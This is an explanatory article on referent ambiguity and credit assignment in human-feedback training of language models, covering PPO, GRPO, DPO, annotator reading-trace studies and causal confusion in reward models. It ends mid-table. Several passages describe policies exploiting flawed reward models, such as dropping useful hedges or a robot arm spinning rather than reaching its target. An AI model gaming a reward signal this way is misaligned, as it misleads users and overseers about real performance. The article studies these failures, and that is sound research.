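# Referent ambiguity in human feedback on long model outputs

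## How one rating of a long response becomes a training signal

Developers train large language models partly on human feedback. People read a model's response and give it a score, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or they choose between two responses. Most of this is whole-response feedback, which applies to the entire response, however long it is. But the person may have been reacting to one sentence, or to a single property such as tone. Referent ambiguity arises when the recorded feedback does not determine its referent, the part or property of the response it is about. This term is not settled, and researchers mostly write about credit assignment, sparse reward, fine-grained feedback or causal confusion, depending on which side of the problem they are working on.

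Suppose a user asks a chatbot how tides work and receives this answer:

Tides are the regular rise and fall of the sea, which happens about twice a day on most coasts. The Moon's gravity is the main cause, and the Sun's gravity adds a smaller pull. High water comes around fifty minutes later each day because the Moon has moved along its orbit. The largest tides come at half moon, when the Sun and the Moon pull at right angles. Tide tables list the times for most harbours, and walkers should always check them before crossing sands.

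The fourth sentence of the answer is false. The largest tides come near new moon and full moon, when the Sun and the Moon pull along the same line, and the smallest come near half moon. The user clicks thumbs-down, and the company stores the prompt, the answer and the rating.

### What the thumbs-down leaves open

An oceanographer who saw the answer and the rating would guess that the rating was about the error in the fourth sentence, but nothing in the stored record supports that guess. The user may have noticed the error, or may have believed it and found the third sentence confusing. A span is a continuous stretch of text inside a response, from one word to several sentences. A 100-token answer (a token is a word or a piece of a word) contains 5,050 different spans, and the rating doesn't identify any of them.

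Even if a rating showed which span the user was judging, it would not show which property of that span they were judging. The last sentence of the tides answer is true, but a user could object that it is irrelevant, which calls for cutting it, or preachy, which calls for rewording it. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had annotators record each error's category and its first and last token. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records neither the category nor the location. The exception was missing information, which annotators could attach only to the response as a whole. An omission has no location in the text, so feedback on the whole response is sometimes as specific as the complaint.

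The referent may also lie outside the response. Suppose the user had first asked when it would be safe to walk out to a tidal island, and the chatbot had declined to answer. The thumbs-down under the tides answer could be a delayed reaction to that refusal. Comparisons between two responses give some protection against this, which a rating of a single response lacks. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes a dialogue dataset from the AI company Anthropic with 170,000 transcripts, each ending in two alternative responses and a label for the one a person preferred. Both alternatives follow the same earlier turns, so irritation about those turns affects both alike.

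### From a preference to a number on the last token

A language model writes one token at a time. The model being trained is called the policy because it is a probability distribution over the next token, given the text so far. Feedback must change those probabilities, and the standard method comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, which the policy learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking is split into preference pairs, in which one response is labelled better than the other, so nine ranked responses yield 36 pairs.

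The pairs serve to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and produces a numerical score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, it sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

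where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, training minimises the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If the reward model scores the tides answer at 0.2 and the annotator's preferred answer at 1.2, it gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the two scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31 and training adjusts the model more.

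The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so any amount that depends only on the prompt, including earlier turns, cancels out. This is the protection just described, in mathematical form. Each response, however, is scored as a whole. If an annotator rejected the tides answer because of the half moon, training pushes down $r$ for all 100 tokens together. The reward model can reduce the loss by using any feature that distinguishes the two responses, so it can learn the wrong one. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response needs a slightly different loss, in which the reward model predicts the rating itself, but that label also applies to the whole text.

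Next, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy toward higher scores. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) assigns the score to the last token, as most implementations do. In the notation of Wu and colleagues, a response of $T$ tokens has reward $r_T = R(x,y)$ at its final position and $r_t = 0$ at every earlier position. If the tides answer scores −1, the last token of the correct sentence about tide tables receives the −1, and the 20 tokens of the false sentence receive zero. Implementations usually add a small penalty at every token for moving away from the model that training started from. This penalty varies from token to token, but it doesn't reflect the annotator's opinion.

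### How the number reaches the other tokens

A single reward on the last token has to influence the tokens before it, since those are where the policy made most of its choices. Algorithms of the policy-gradient family change the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The gradient term is the direction that makes token $y_t$ more probable in its context. The advantage, $A_t$, sets how strongly the update raises the token's probability or, when negative, lowers it. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each token, sentence or step contributed to the reward, which in practice means choosing $A_t$.

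Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm in the InstructGPT recipe, fills in the advantages with the help of a value model. This is a further network that predicts, from the text so far, what reward the finished response will get. Write $V(s_t)$ for its prediction just before token $t$. The surprise at that token is $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, the change in the forecast plus any reward on the spot, and the advantage adds up the surprises from that point onward:

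$$A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{t'-t}\, \delta_{t'}.$$

The constant $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\lambda$ controls how far back a prediction error affects the training signal for earlier tokens. Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and the value model is ideal. Its predicted reward is 0 through the first three sentences, drops to −1 at the word "half", and stays there. The final reward of −1 matches this prediction, so the sentence on tide tables receives no penalty. With $\lambda = 0$, the whole penalty falls on "half". With $\lambda = 0.95$, a token 20 places earlier receives −0.36 and a token 60 places earlier receives −0.05. If each sentence is 20 tokens long and "half" is the sixth token of its sentence, these penalties total about 19, of which about 14 fall on the three correct sentences before the error.

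In practice, value models learn from the same scalar they are supposed to distribute. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), the value model has the same architecture as the reward model but can output a number at any token of the response, and it is trained to minimise the squared error between its predictions and the reward that followed. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that it is hard to train a value function to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score. Even an excellent value model only predicts the reward model's score, so if the reward model has learned to give advice to walkers lower scores, the value model will place the drop in the fifth sentence.

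*DeepSeekMath* dropped the value model, which is about as large as the policy and correspondingly expensive, and introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in its place. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, describe GRPO as often seen as PPO's successor in the role of most widely adopted method. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, 64 of them in the original experiments. The reward model scores each one, and response $i$ gets the advantage

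$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

at every one of its tokens. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive the uniformity in a few lines. All rewards before the end are zero, so the reward still to come is the same number seen from every position. The group mean is one number for the whole prompt. The difference between them cannot depend on $t$.

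In the tides example, suppose the policy writes four answers, two with reward 1 and two, including the one above, with reward 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantage of the answer above is −1. The update lowers the probability of 100 tokens, 80 of which are in correct sentences. The other 20 include "when the Sun and the Moon pull at right angles", which accurately describes half moon. Lowering the probability of a correct sentence because of an error elsewhere is credit misassignment, which means rewarding or penalising text that did not cause the judgment.

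*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives a way to quantify this by assuming, for analysis, that the advantage is a sum of hidden contributions, one per token. Each token's update is then its own contribution plus those of all other tokens, which the paper treats as noise and calls aliased credit. If each of the 20 tokens in the false sentence contributed −0.05 and all other tokens contributed 0, a token in a correct sentence would receive −1, all of it aliased credit. A token in the false sentence would also receive −1, of which only −0.05 is its own contribution and the other −0.95 is aliased credit.

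The figure of 80 in 100 counts tokens and does not measure their share of the damage, because equal advantages do not produce equal changes. At the network's output layer, the push on a chosen token is proportional to one minus its probability. A token that the policy gave a probability of 99 per cent therefore barely moves, while one it gave around 50 per cent moves much more. Much of any fluent sentence consists of tokens that were nearly certain.

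The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage in GRPO as depending entirely on how a response compares with its peers for the same prompt. This matters for feedback on errors a model makes consistently. If all four answers contain the half-moon error and score 0, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips both the reward model and the sampling, and trains the policy on preference pairs directly. Its loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with an implicit score in place of $r$, namely $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model and $\beta$ a constant that limits drift. According to the derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization*, each training step moves the parameters in the direction

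$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The factor in front is a single number per pair, and it is larger when the policy ranks the two responses wrongly. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the second gradient contains one term for each token of the losing response, all with the same negative weight. The update therefore lowers the probability of the true sentences about the Moon along with that of the false one.

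There is an exception when the two responses begin identically. If the preferred answer repeats the first three sentences word for word and then places the largest tides at new and full moon, the first 60 tokens occur in identical contexts in both responses. Their contributions to the training signal have opposite signs and cancel exactly. The contributions from the fifth sentence do not cancel exactly, even if its wording is the same in both responses, because the text before it differs.

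However, very similar responses cause a problem of their own. DPO can lower the probability of the preferred response along with that of the rejected one, because the loss falls as long as the gap between them widens. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that the preferred response's probability tends to fall more when the policy's internal representations of the two responses are more similar. Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" could sharply raise the probability of "Yes". In an experiment meant to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent.

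### When the misplaced penalties cancel out

Uniform penalties look worse in a single update than over a training run. Suppose the policy writes 1,000 answers containing the sentence about the Moon's gravity. Half of them also contain the half-moon error and receive −1, while the other half receive +1. The gravity sentence is pushed down 500 times and up 500 times, while the false sentence is pushed down 500 times and never up. Mishra and colleagues accordingly describe the reward of a finished response as an unbiased but high-variance estimate of the value of each token in it.

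This is more reassuring with many answers than with few. If chance determines which answers contain the error, the net push on the gravity sentence typically differs from zero by roughly the square root of the number of answers. After 1,000 answers that is about 32, compared with 500 on the false sentence. After ten answers it is about 3, compared with 5.

Some of the averaging happens within a single GRPO update. Sullivan and Koller (2025) proved in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that when several responses in a group share an identical opening, the shared tokens in effect receive the mean reward of those responses. In their training run with groups of six responses to mathematics problems, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no shared opening. The theorem applies only to openings that match token for token, so it does not cover an idea that responses share but word differently, such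 as the Moon's pull explained in four different ways.

Sullivan and Koller also show how accurate averages can harm training. In a group of six responses, three share an opening. One of these three gets the highest reward in the group, 1, and the other two get 0. The remaining three responses get 0.5 each. The shared opening has a mean reward of 0.33 against 0.42 for the group, which gives it an advantage of −0.22, so the update makes the start of the best response less likely. The estimate is correct, since under the current policy that opening did lead to worse answers on average, but it can still steer training away from the best available response. In one configuration of a toy task, policies trained with GRPO produced the best path early on but had stopped producing it by the end of all five runs. With a correction for the number of responses that share an opening, they produced it about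 75 per cent of the time.

This cancellation requires correct sentences to appear equally often in approved and rejected answers, which fresh sampling from the policy tends to ensure. But that sampling needs more judgments than people can supply. The InstructGPT reward model was therefore trained on comparisons from 33,000 prompts and then used in place of the annotators during reinforcement learning. Repeated sampling averages out credit that is misplaced relative to the reward model's scores, but it does not correct the reward model's mistakes about what the annotators meant. DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, with no fresh samples. If the rejected answers in that set contain advice to walkers more often than the preferred ones do, the pushes on that advice add up instead of cancelling, and more data collected in the same way will only confirm the result.

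Penalising a bad answer can also make similar good answers less likely. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, had small models write eight responses to each mathematics question and kept the questions with both right and wrong responses. For each question they restored the original parameters, performed one GRPO update, and measured how the likelihood of the correct responses had changed. On some questions it hardly rose, and on others it fell. The wrong responses to these questions were often nearly right, or had the right answer in the wrong format. Setting the negative advantages to zero gave much larger gains in likelihood on many of the affected questions. But average performance after a full training run was 1.3 per cent lower than with ordinary GRPO, so the penalties were also useful. Their result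 is most concerning for nearly right responses like the tides answer, in which four of the five sentences are correct.

### Annotator error, disagreement and credit assignment

Referent ambiguity is different from annotator error, though the two are easy to confuse. A user who believes the half-moon claim and clicks thumbs-up has made a mistake that a more careful rater would correct. The thumbs-down in the example is not a mistake, because the answer deserves a poor rating. A flawless annotator clicking the same button would leave the same uncertainty about the reason.

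Disagreement between people is harder to distinguish from referent ambiguity in the data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreement must reflect real differences in taste, but some could come from people with the same standards attending to different sentences, and the percentage cannot separate the two. Wu and colleagues provide some evidence that the second kind exists. Their annotators agreed more on specific kinds of error than on which of two responses was better overall, although they seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. Agreement can also hide the ambiguity, because if one person rejects the tides answer for its astronomy and another for its lecturing tone, both ratings are recorded as the same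 thumbs-down.

The credit assignment problem is wider than referent ambiguity, since it exists even when the reward is exact. Much current training replaces human judgment with automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests, though human preferences are still used for more subjective tasks. It is clear what such a check refers to, but Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, note that it does not show where the reasoning went wrong. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, describe the result as one scalar for hundreds or thousands of tokens. *TACO* (2026), which deals with models that call software tools, gives the example of training that penalises a correct early part of a response whenever a later tool call spoils the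 answer.

Human feedback can therefore leave out two pieces of information: what the person was reacting to, and which of the policy's earlier choices produced it. Knowing the first is not enough to determine the second. A user who highlights the fourth sentence has fixed the referent, but the highlight also covers the accurate clause about right angles, and it does not show whether the trouble began at "half" or with an earlier choice of words that made "half" likely. The user could often have named the referent when clicking, but has no way of knowing what led the model to write "half".

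## What annotators read before they choose between two responses

The false sentence in the tides answer is the fourth of five, so a user who stops reading after the third cannot be reacting to it. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded annotators' progress through the text before they chose between two responses. They removed the longest tenth of the items from the helpful part of Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data, the dialogue dataset that *Direct Preference Optimization* describes, and drew 1,000 comparisons at random from the rest. Three people judged each comparison. The 300 participants were native English speakers on the crowdsourcing platform Prolific, and each earned $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons. The resulting dataset is called PreferRead.

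### From mouse movements to reading times

Participants saw a prompt and two responses, all blurred, and could read them only by moving the mouse over the text, which brought a small patch into focus. The technique comes from *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)* (2024) and is suitable for remote work because it needs no eye tracker. Its reading times correlate strongly with those from eye tracking, according to *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing* (2025). Psychologists had mostly used it with one or two sentences, but a prompt and two responses in PreferRead averaged 356 words in total.

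The software logged when the cursor entered and left each character. De Langis and colleagues added up the character times for each visit to a word and discarded visits shorter than 160 milliseconds or longer than four seconds. A shorter visit suggests that the cursor was only passing, and a longer one that the reader was distracted. If the cursor crosses "gravity" in 90 milliseconds and later returns for 400, the word's reading time is 400 milliseconds. Coverage is the share of words with at least one remaining visit. The researchers dropped the 1.9 per cent of trials in which coverage was below 10 per cent.

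### Skipped endings and second looks

On average, annotators covered 55 per cent of the words in the responses and 59 per cent of those in the prompt. They rarely skipped words at the start of a response but skipped more as it went on. They also skipped more words in the response they rejected (21.7 on average) than in the one they chose (15.6). Rejected responses were slightly shorter (130 words against 142), so length is unlikely to explain the difference. De Langis and colleagues suspect that annotators often recognise the weaker response early and stop reading it.

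In 54 per cent of trials, annotators also returned to a section they had already left. A section counted as read if they spent at least a second in it. They re-read the chosen response in 38.4 per cent of trials, the prompt in 26.1 per cent and the rejected response in 25.4 per cent. Of those who re-read anything, 74 per cent returned last to the response they chose, apparently as a final check before submitting. The end of a rejected response therefore tends to get the least attention, although the label applies to it as much as to the opening.

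The same can happen with a response that an annotator prefers. Suppose an annotator compares the tides answer with one that is accurate throughout but begins clumsily. The annotator reads three sentences of each and chooses the tides answer, which is a sound judgment of the text they have read. Training then rewards the whole answer, including the half-moon error.

An annotator can reasonably reject a response without finishing it if the first sentence misunderstands the question, because the rest is unlikely to save it. The label is then correct for the response as a whole, but penalising the later sentences still misassigns credit.

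### Reading patterns and agreement

If partial reading caused disagreement, developers could find many of the affected labels by having several people judge each pair of responses. PreferRead gives little support for this. Its annotators agreed only modestly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If people choose both options equally often, that corresponds to two annotators making the same choice about 62 per cent of the time. De Langis and colleagues then compared pairs of annotators who had made the same choice with pairs who had not.

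| Measure | Agreed | Disagreed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves between sections before choosing | 2.42 | 2.56 | 0.001 |
| Reading time per word | 315 ms | 338 ms | 0.006 |
| Share of words covered | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.683 |
| Overlap in the words they focused on | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.021 |

Only the differences in moves and reading time were significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed. Going back and forth between the two responses happened in about 18 per cent of cases. It was more common among annotators who disagreed and probably reflects indecision.

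Coverage was almost the same in both groups, which is some evidence that skimming does not make labels erratic. But we can't tell from agreement whether the unread text mattered. If three annotators all stop after the third sentence of the tides answer, they will agree and all miss the error.

The last measure in the table is the most relevant to the referent. It divides the number of words that both annotators focused on by the number that at least one of them focused on. Even annotators who chose the same response scored only 16 per cent. They may have chosen it for different reasons, but the low score could also come from noise in the mouse movements, since two people who each lingered on a random 28 per cent of the words would get the same score.

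### How much of the text went unread

Readers recognise many words without looking straight at them, so coverage of 55 per cent does not mean that annotators left the other 45 per cent of the text unread. Esteve, Perea and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences in word skipping during reading in English as L2*, put the usual skipping rate at about one word in three, with some people skipping almost every other word. Readers skip short and common words most often. In *Can We ‘Read’ the Eye-Movement Patterns of Readers?*, they skipped the Dutch word for "he" between 77 and 86 per cent of the time, depending on the type of reader.

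*OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison. It used a laboratory eye tracker on 24 people as they judged pairs of chatbot responses. The responses averaged only 58 words, yet readers' eyes never paused on 51 per cent of the words. PreferRead's coverage figure could therefore come from people who read to the end.

The skipping counts are also hard to interpret, because de Langis and colleagues do not define a skipped word. At 55 per cent coverage, a 136-word response has about 61 uncovered words, so the averages of 16 and 22 must refer to something narrower. The position of the skipped words is better evidence, because function words occur throughout a text and so do not explain why skipping increases towards the end. They also do not explain why skipping is heavier in rejected responses.

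The interface may have exaggerated the effect. Uncovering text with a mouse is slow, the main complaint in a pilot study, and participants earned the same however much they read. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern without blurring in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*. Their 59 crowd workers put their own questions to models including GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while software used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. This method is poor at identifying single words but can show roughly how far down a text someone is. Workers focused on the early part of medium and long responses, but reached the end of short ones quickly and reread them. One group barely read the responses, even though the researchers had already removed some workers who viewed little of the text and wrote weak summaries.

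This suggests that the problem grows with length. PreferRead probably understates it for long answers, because its responses averaged under 150 words, none was longer than 338, and the longest items were missing from the sample.

### Attention and reasons

A passage that an annotator reads closely is not necessarily the reason for their choice. One PreferRead annotator, comparing two answers about flavourings for beef patties, spent a long time on a strange remark about mayonnaise as a weapon. The remark was in the response they chose, but it seems unlikely to be why they chose it. *A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles* (2022) likewise found a substantial difference between the words that held readers' gaze and the words that people marked as important to a text's style.

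Studies disagree on whether people pay more attention to the responses they prefer. Chang and colleagues found that the further people read into a response, the more likely they were to prefer it. A classifier that used their gaze and mouse traces predicted 64 per cent of choices, compared with about 55 per cent for models that used only the text. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues measured slightly more reading time per word on rejected responses. However, their participants rated each response separately before choosing, which gave them less opportunity to abandon one, and the "preferred" and "rejected" labels came from the original dataset rather than the participants' own choices. Neither study settles whether reading more of a response leads people to prefer it or whether they keep reading because they already like it.

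Annotators can also state their reasons. After each choice in PreferRead, they selected one of five reasons: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful, or other. The first four describe a property but not where it appears in the response, so selecting "more accurate" would not identify the half-moon sentence. The association between the stated reason and agreement fell just short of significance.

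Written reasons can be more specific, but people are surprisingly bad at keeping them attached to the right response. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, gave 50 annotators short pairs from the same Helpful-Harmless data. In four of each person's 20 trials, the page after the choice showed the response they had rejected, presented it as their selection and asked them to justify it. In 91 per cent of these 200 trials, the annotator did not report the switch. The justifications divided as follows:

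- 34.5 per cent matched the response the annotator had originally chosen.
- 21 per cent matched the substituted response.
- 35.5 per cent were too vague to match either, such as "Good response. I like it".
- 9 per cent pointed out the switch.

One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. They were then shown the other answer and praised the statement in it that the morning star is the brightest object in the sky after the Sun and the Moon.

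The first group suggests that many annotators had a reason and could remember it. The second shows that annotators can write a specific, sincere reason that describes a response they had rejected. The percentages may not apply to ordinary annotation, because language models did the initial sorting and the justification page showed only one response. The experiment also doesn't show how reliable reasons are when people give them while they can still see both responses.

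### Repeating the same choice

If a choice depends on which part of a response catches the annotator's attention, the same person may choose differently on another day. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people prefer chatbot responses that use stored personal information, includes a small test of this. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 cases, or 68 per cent. They repeated 73.9 per cent of the choices they had first marked as "much better" and 58.6 per cent of those marked "slightly better".

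Annotators could also choose "about the same", so some of the 24 changes may have been to a tie. With so few comparisons, the 68 per cent has a margin of error of around 11 percentage points, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

Ratings of single responses also fluctuate. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a public dataset with scores out of 100, for near-duplicate items rated by the same person. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. The prompt and response were identical in 44 of those 136 pairs. In the rest, real differences between the items may explain some of the gaps.

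One annotator scored the same neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what was salient at the time. If so, the two scores had different referents. Another annotator scored an identical exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100. A shifting referent is a poor explanation here because a greeting contains so little to react to, and the researchers conclude that there was no real preference to measure.

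People answer some other questions more consistently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay, with the order reversed, no rating changed by more than one point. Different annotators also agreed more about similarity of form (a correlation of 0.69) than about overall similarity (0.47), but specifying meaning did not raise agreement (0.45). However, these ratings measured similarity rather than preference, and on a preference scale a one-point change can turn a slight preference into a tie.

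These repeat studies did not record what people read each time, so a changed choice could reflect either a shift of attention or a weak preference. A more direct test would be to rewrite only the sentences an annotator had skipped and ask them to choose again. Traces like those in PreferRead would show which sentences the annotator skipped.

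## Reward models that credit the wrong feature

When harmless text appears more often in rejected answers than in approved ones, the penalties it wrongly receives add up instead of cancelling out, and the reward model learns to score it low.

Suppose a chatbot answers questions on many topics. A false claim, E, occurs in 30 per cent of its answers, and users click thumbs-down on those answers and no others. A hedging sentence, H, such as "Details may vary from place to place", makes no difference to their ratings. But the chatbot hedges mostly on topics it knows poorly, so H occurs in 80 per cent of the answers with E and 20 per cent of those without it. A thousand answers then divide as follows:

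| | With the hedge (H) | Without the hedge |
|---|---|---|
| With the false claim (E) | 240, all disliked | 60, all disliked |
| Without the false claim | 140, none disliked | 560, none disliked |

Users dislike 240 of the 380 hedged answers (63 per cent) and 60 of the 620 unhedged ones (about 10 per cent). If a reward model can recognise the hedge but not the false claim, it fits the ratings best by scoring hedged answers lower. More ratings collected in the same way won't correct this, because they only bring the model's estimates closer to 63 and 10 per cent. Comparisons have the same problem. If annotators always reject the answer with the false claim when only one contains it, and otherwise choose at random, they will prefer an unhedged answer to a hedged one 77 per cent of the time.

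A policy trained on this reward model would learn to stop hedging. Once H was gone from every answer, the reward model would predict 90 per cent approval, up from 70. Actual approval would stay at 70 per cent, because the false claims would remain. Readers would also lose a useful warning, since the hedged answers were the most likely to be wrong.

### When a model can separate the error from the hedge

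A reward model can learn that E matters and H doesn't if it can recognise E and the data include enough answers with one but not the other. In the table, users dislike all 60 answers that contain only E and approve all 140 that contain only H. A model that detected false claims perfectly could predict every rating without using the hedge.

An imperfect check for errors leaves some of the bias in place. Suppose the model recognises half of the false claims. Among the answers in which it finds nothing wrong, users still dislike 46 per cent of the hedged ones and 5 per cent of the others, so the hedge still signals errors the model missed. This is probably common, because a stock phrase is much easier to recognise than a subtle mistake about tides. If the hedge occurred in every answer with an error and in no others, even a perfect check would not help, because no rating could show which of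 the two mattered.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) formalise these conditions in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. The model must capture every feature that influences the ratings, and every combination of those features must have some chance of appearing, a requirement they call latent positivity. They also require that no hidden trait of the raters influence both the texts they see and the choices they make. Doctors, for example, may ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon and like them. A reward model trained on their choices could then favour jargon in answers to everyone.

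One experiment tested the effect of correlated features using UltraFeedback, a public dataset with separate scores for the truthfulness and instruction-following of each response. Each preference was computed from a weighted sum of the two scores, one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and reward models were trained on only the texts and preferences. The models were then tested on new pairs with the same correlation between the two features, and on pairs with a negative correlation.

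| Correlation in training | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same correlation (%) | 69.3 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| Accuracy, negative correlation (%) | 64.5 | 62.0 | 59.7 | 57.8 |

The usual test on held-out data from the same source would have missed most of the loss in accuracy. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third column is close to ordinary practice. Something other than the correlation causes some of the loss, since accuracy drops by almost five points even when the features are uncorrelated in training.

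### Causal confusion

Researchers call this kind of failure causal confusion, in which a model comes to depend on a feature that accompanies the outcome without causing it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the narrower term "reward confusion" for causal confusion in reward learning.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is an early systematic study of this problem in simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target. A reward model trained on 52,326 comparisons picked the better movement in 96.6 per cent of test pairs, but under a policy trained on that model, the arm folded up and spun instead, reaching the target only 10 per cent of the time. A policy trained on the true reward reached it 83 per cent of the time.

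Another task was to feed a person with a spoon. The spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face, so moving it towards the back of the head usually moved it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, and gave its highest scores when the spoon went past the mouth and behind the head. Measuring the model's accuracy on the original comparisons would not have revealed this error, because few if any of them showed a spoon behind the head.

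### Adding a reason to each comparison

A preference doesn't identify its cause, so the obvious remedy is to ask people for their reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a robot simulator. An arm faces two cubes of different sizes and colours, and the simulated user always prefers it to handle the larger one. In training, the larger cube is always red when the task is to pick up or pull a cube, and always blue when the task is to place or push one. The test swaps the colours, so a reward model that has learned "red" for picking will favour the smaller cube.

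Each comparison comes with the reason "the cube is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, uses this sentence to split the reward into an explained part and a residual part. A frozen language model converts the task description into a vector $\theta$ and the reason into a vector $\psi$. A trainable encoder converts each recorded movement $\tau$ into a vector $\phi(\tau)$, and the reward is the inner product $\phi(\tau)^\top\theta$. ReCouPLe divides $\phi(\tau)$ into a component parallel to the reason and a remainder perpendicular to it:

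$$\phi_\parallel(\tau) = \frac{\phi(\tau)^\top \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp(\tau) = \phi(\tau) - \phi_\parallel(\tau).$$

The explained reward is $r_\parallel = \phi_\parallel^\top\theta$ and the residual reward is $r_\perp = \phi_\perp^\top\theta$. For a preferred movement $\tau_w$ and a rejected one $\tau_l$, training minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

- The reason loss, $-\log\sigma\big(r_\parallel(\tau_w) - r_\parallel(\tau_l)\big)$, is the Bradley–Terry loss applied to the explained reward alone.
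- The consistency loss, $\big(r_\perp(\tau_w) - r_\perp(\tau_l)\big)^2$, penalises any difference in the residual reward, so that features outside the stated reason can't account for the choice.
- The ratio penalty, $\max\big(0, \frac{|r_\parallel|}{|r_\parallel|+|r_\perp|+\epsilon} - \alpha\big)$, applies when the explained part exceeds a share $\alpha$ of the total. It keeps the residual part from shrinking to nothing. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

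Suppose the vectors have two dimensions, with $\psi = (1, 0)$ and $\theta = (0.6, 0.8)$. If the encoder places the large red cube at $(1, 1)$ and the small blue one at $(0, 0)$, the explained rewards differ by 0.6 and the residual rewards by 0.8. The consistency loss is 0.64. Training reduces it by bringing the cubes' second coordinates together, which leaves the first coordinate to explain the preference.

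This version is called ReCouPLe-EC, for equality constraint. A looser version, ReCouPLe-IC, replaces the consistency loss with $-\log\sigma(d_\parallel - d_\perp)$ plus an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on the total reward, where $d_\parallel$ is the explained difference and $d_\perp$ is the residual one. It requires only that $d_\parallel$ be larger than $d_\perp$, which suits data in which people have several reasons for a choice.

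Hwang and colleagues compared both versions with Bradley–Terry models trained without reasons, on one task or on several. Another baseline, Reason-Feature Preference (RFP), uses the reasons in a second Bradley–Terry loss on the score $\phi(\tau)^\top\psi$ but leaves the residual reward unconstrained. The table gives accuracy after the colour swap for models trained on numerical descriptions of the scene and models trained on images. Every model except the single-task baseline learned two tasks together.

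| Reward model | Pick | Place | Pick, images | Push, images |
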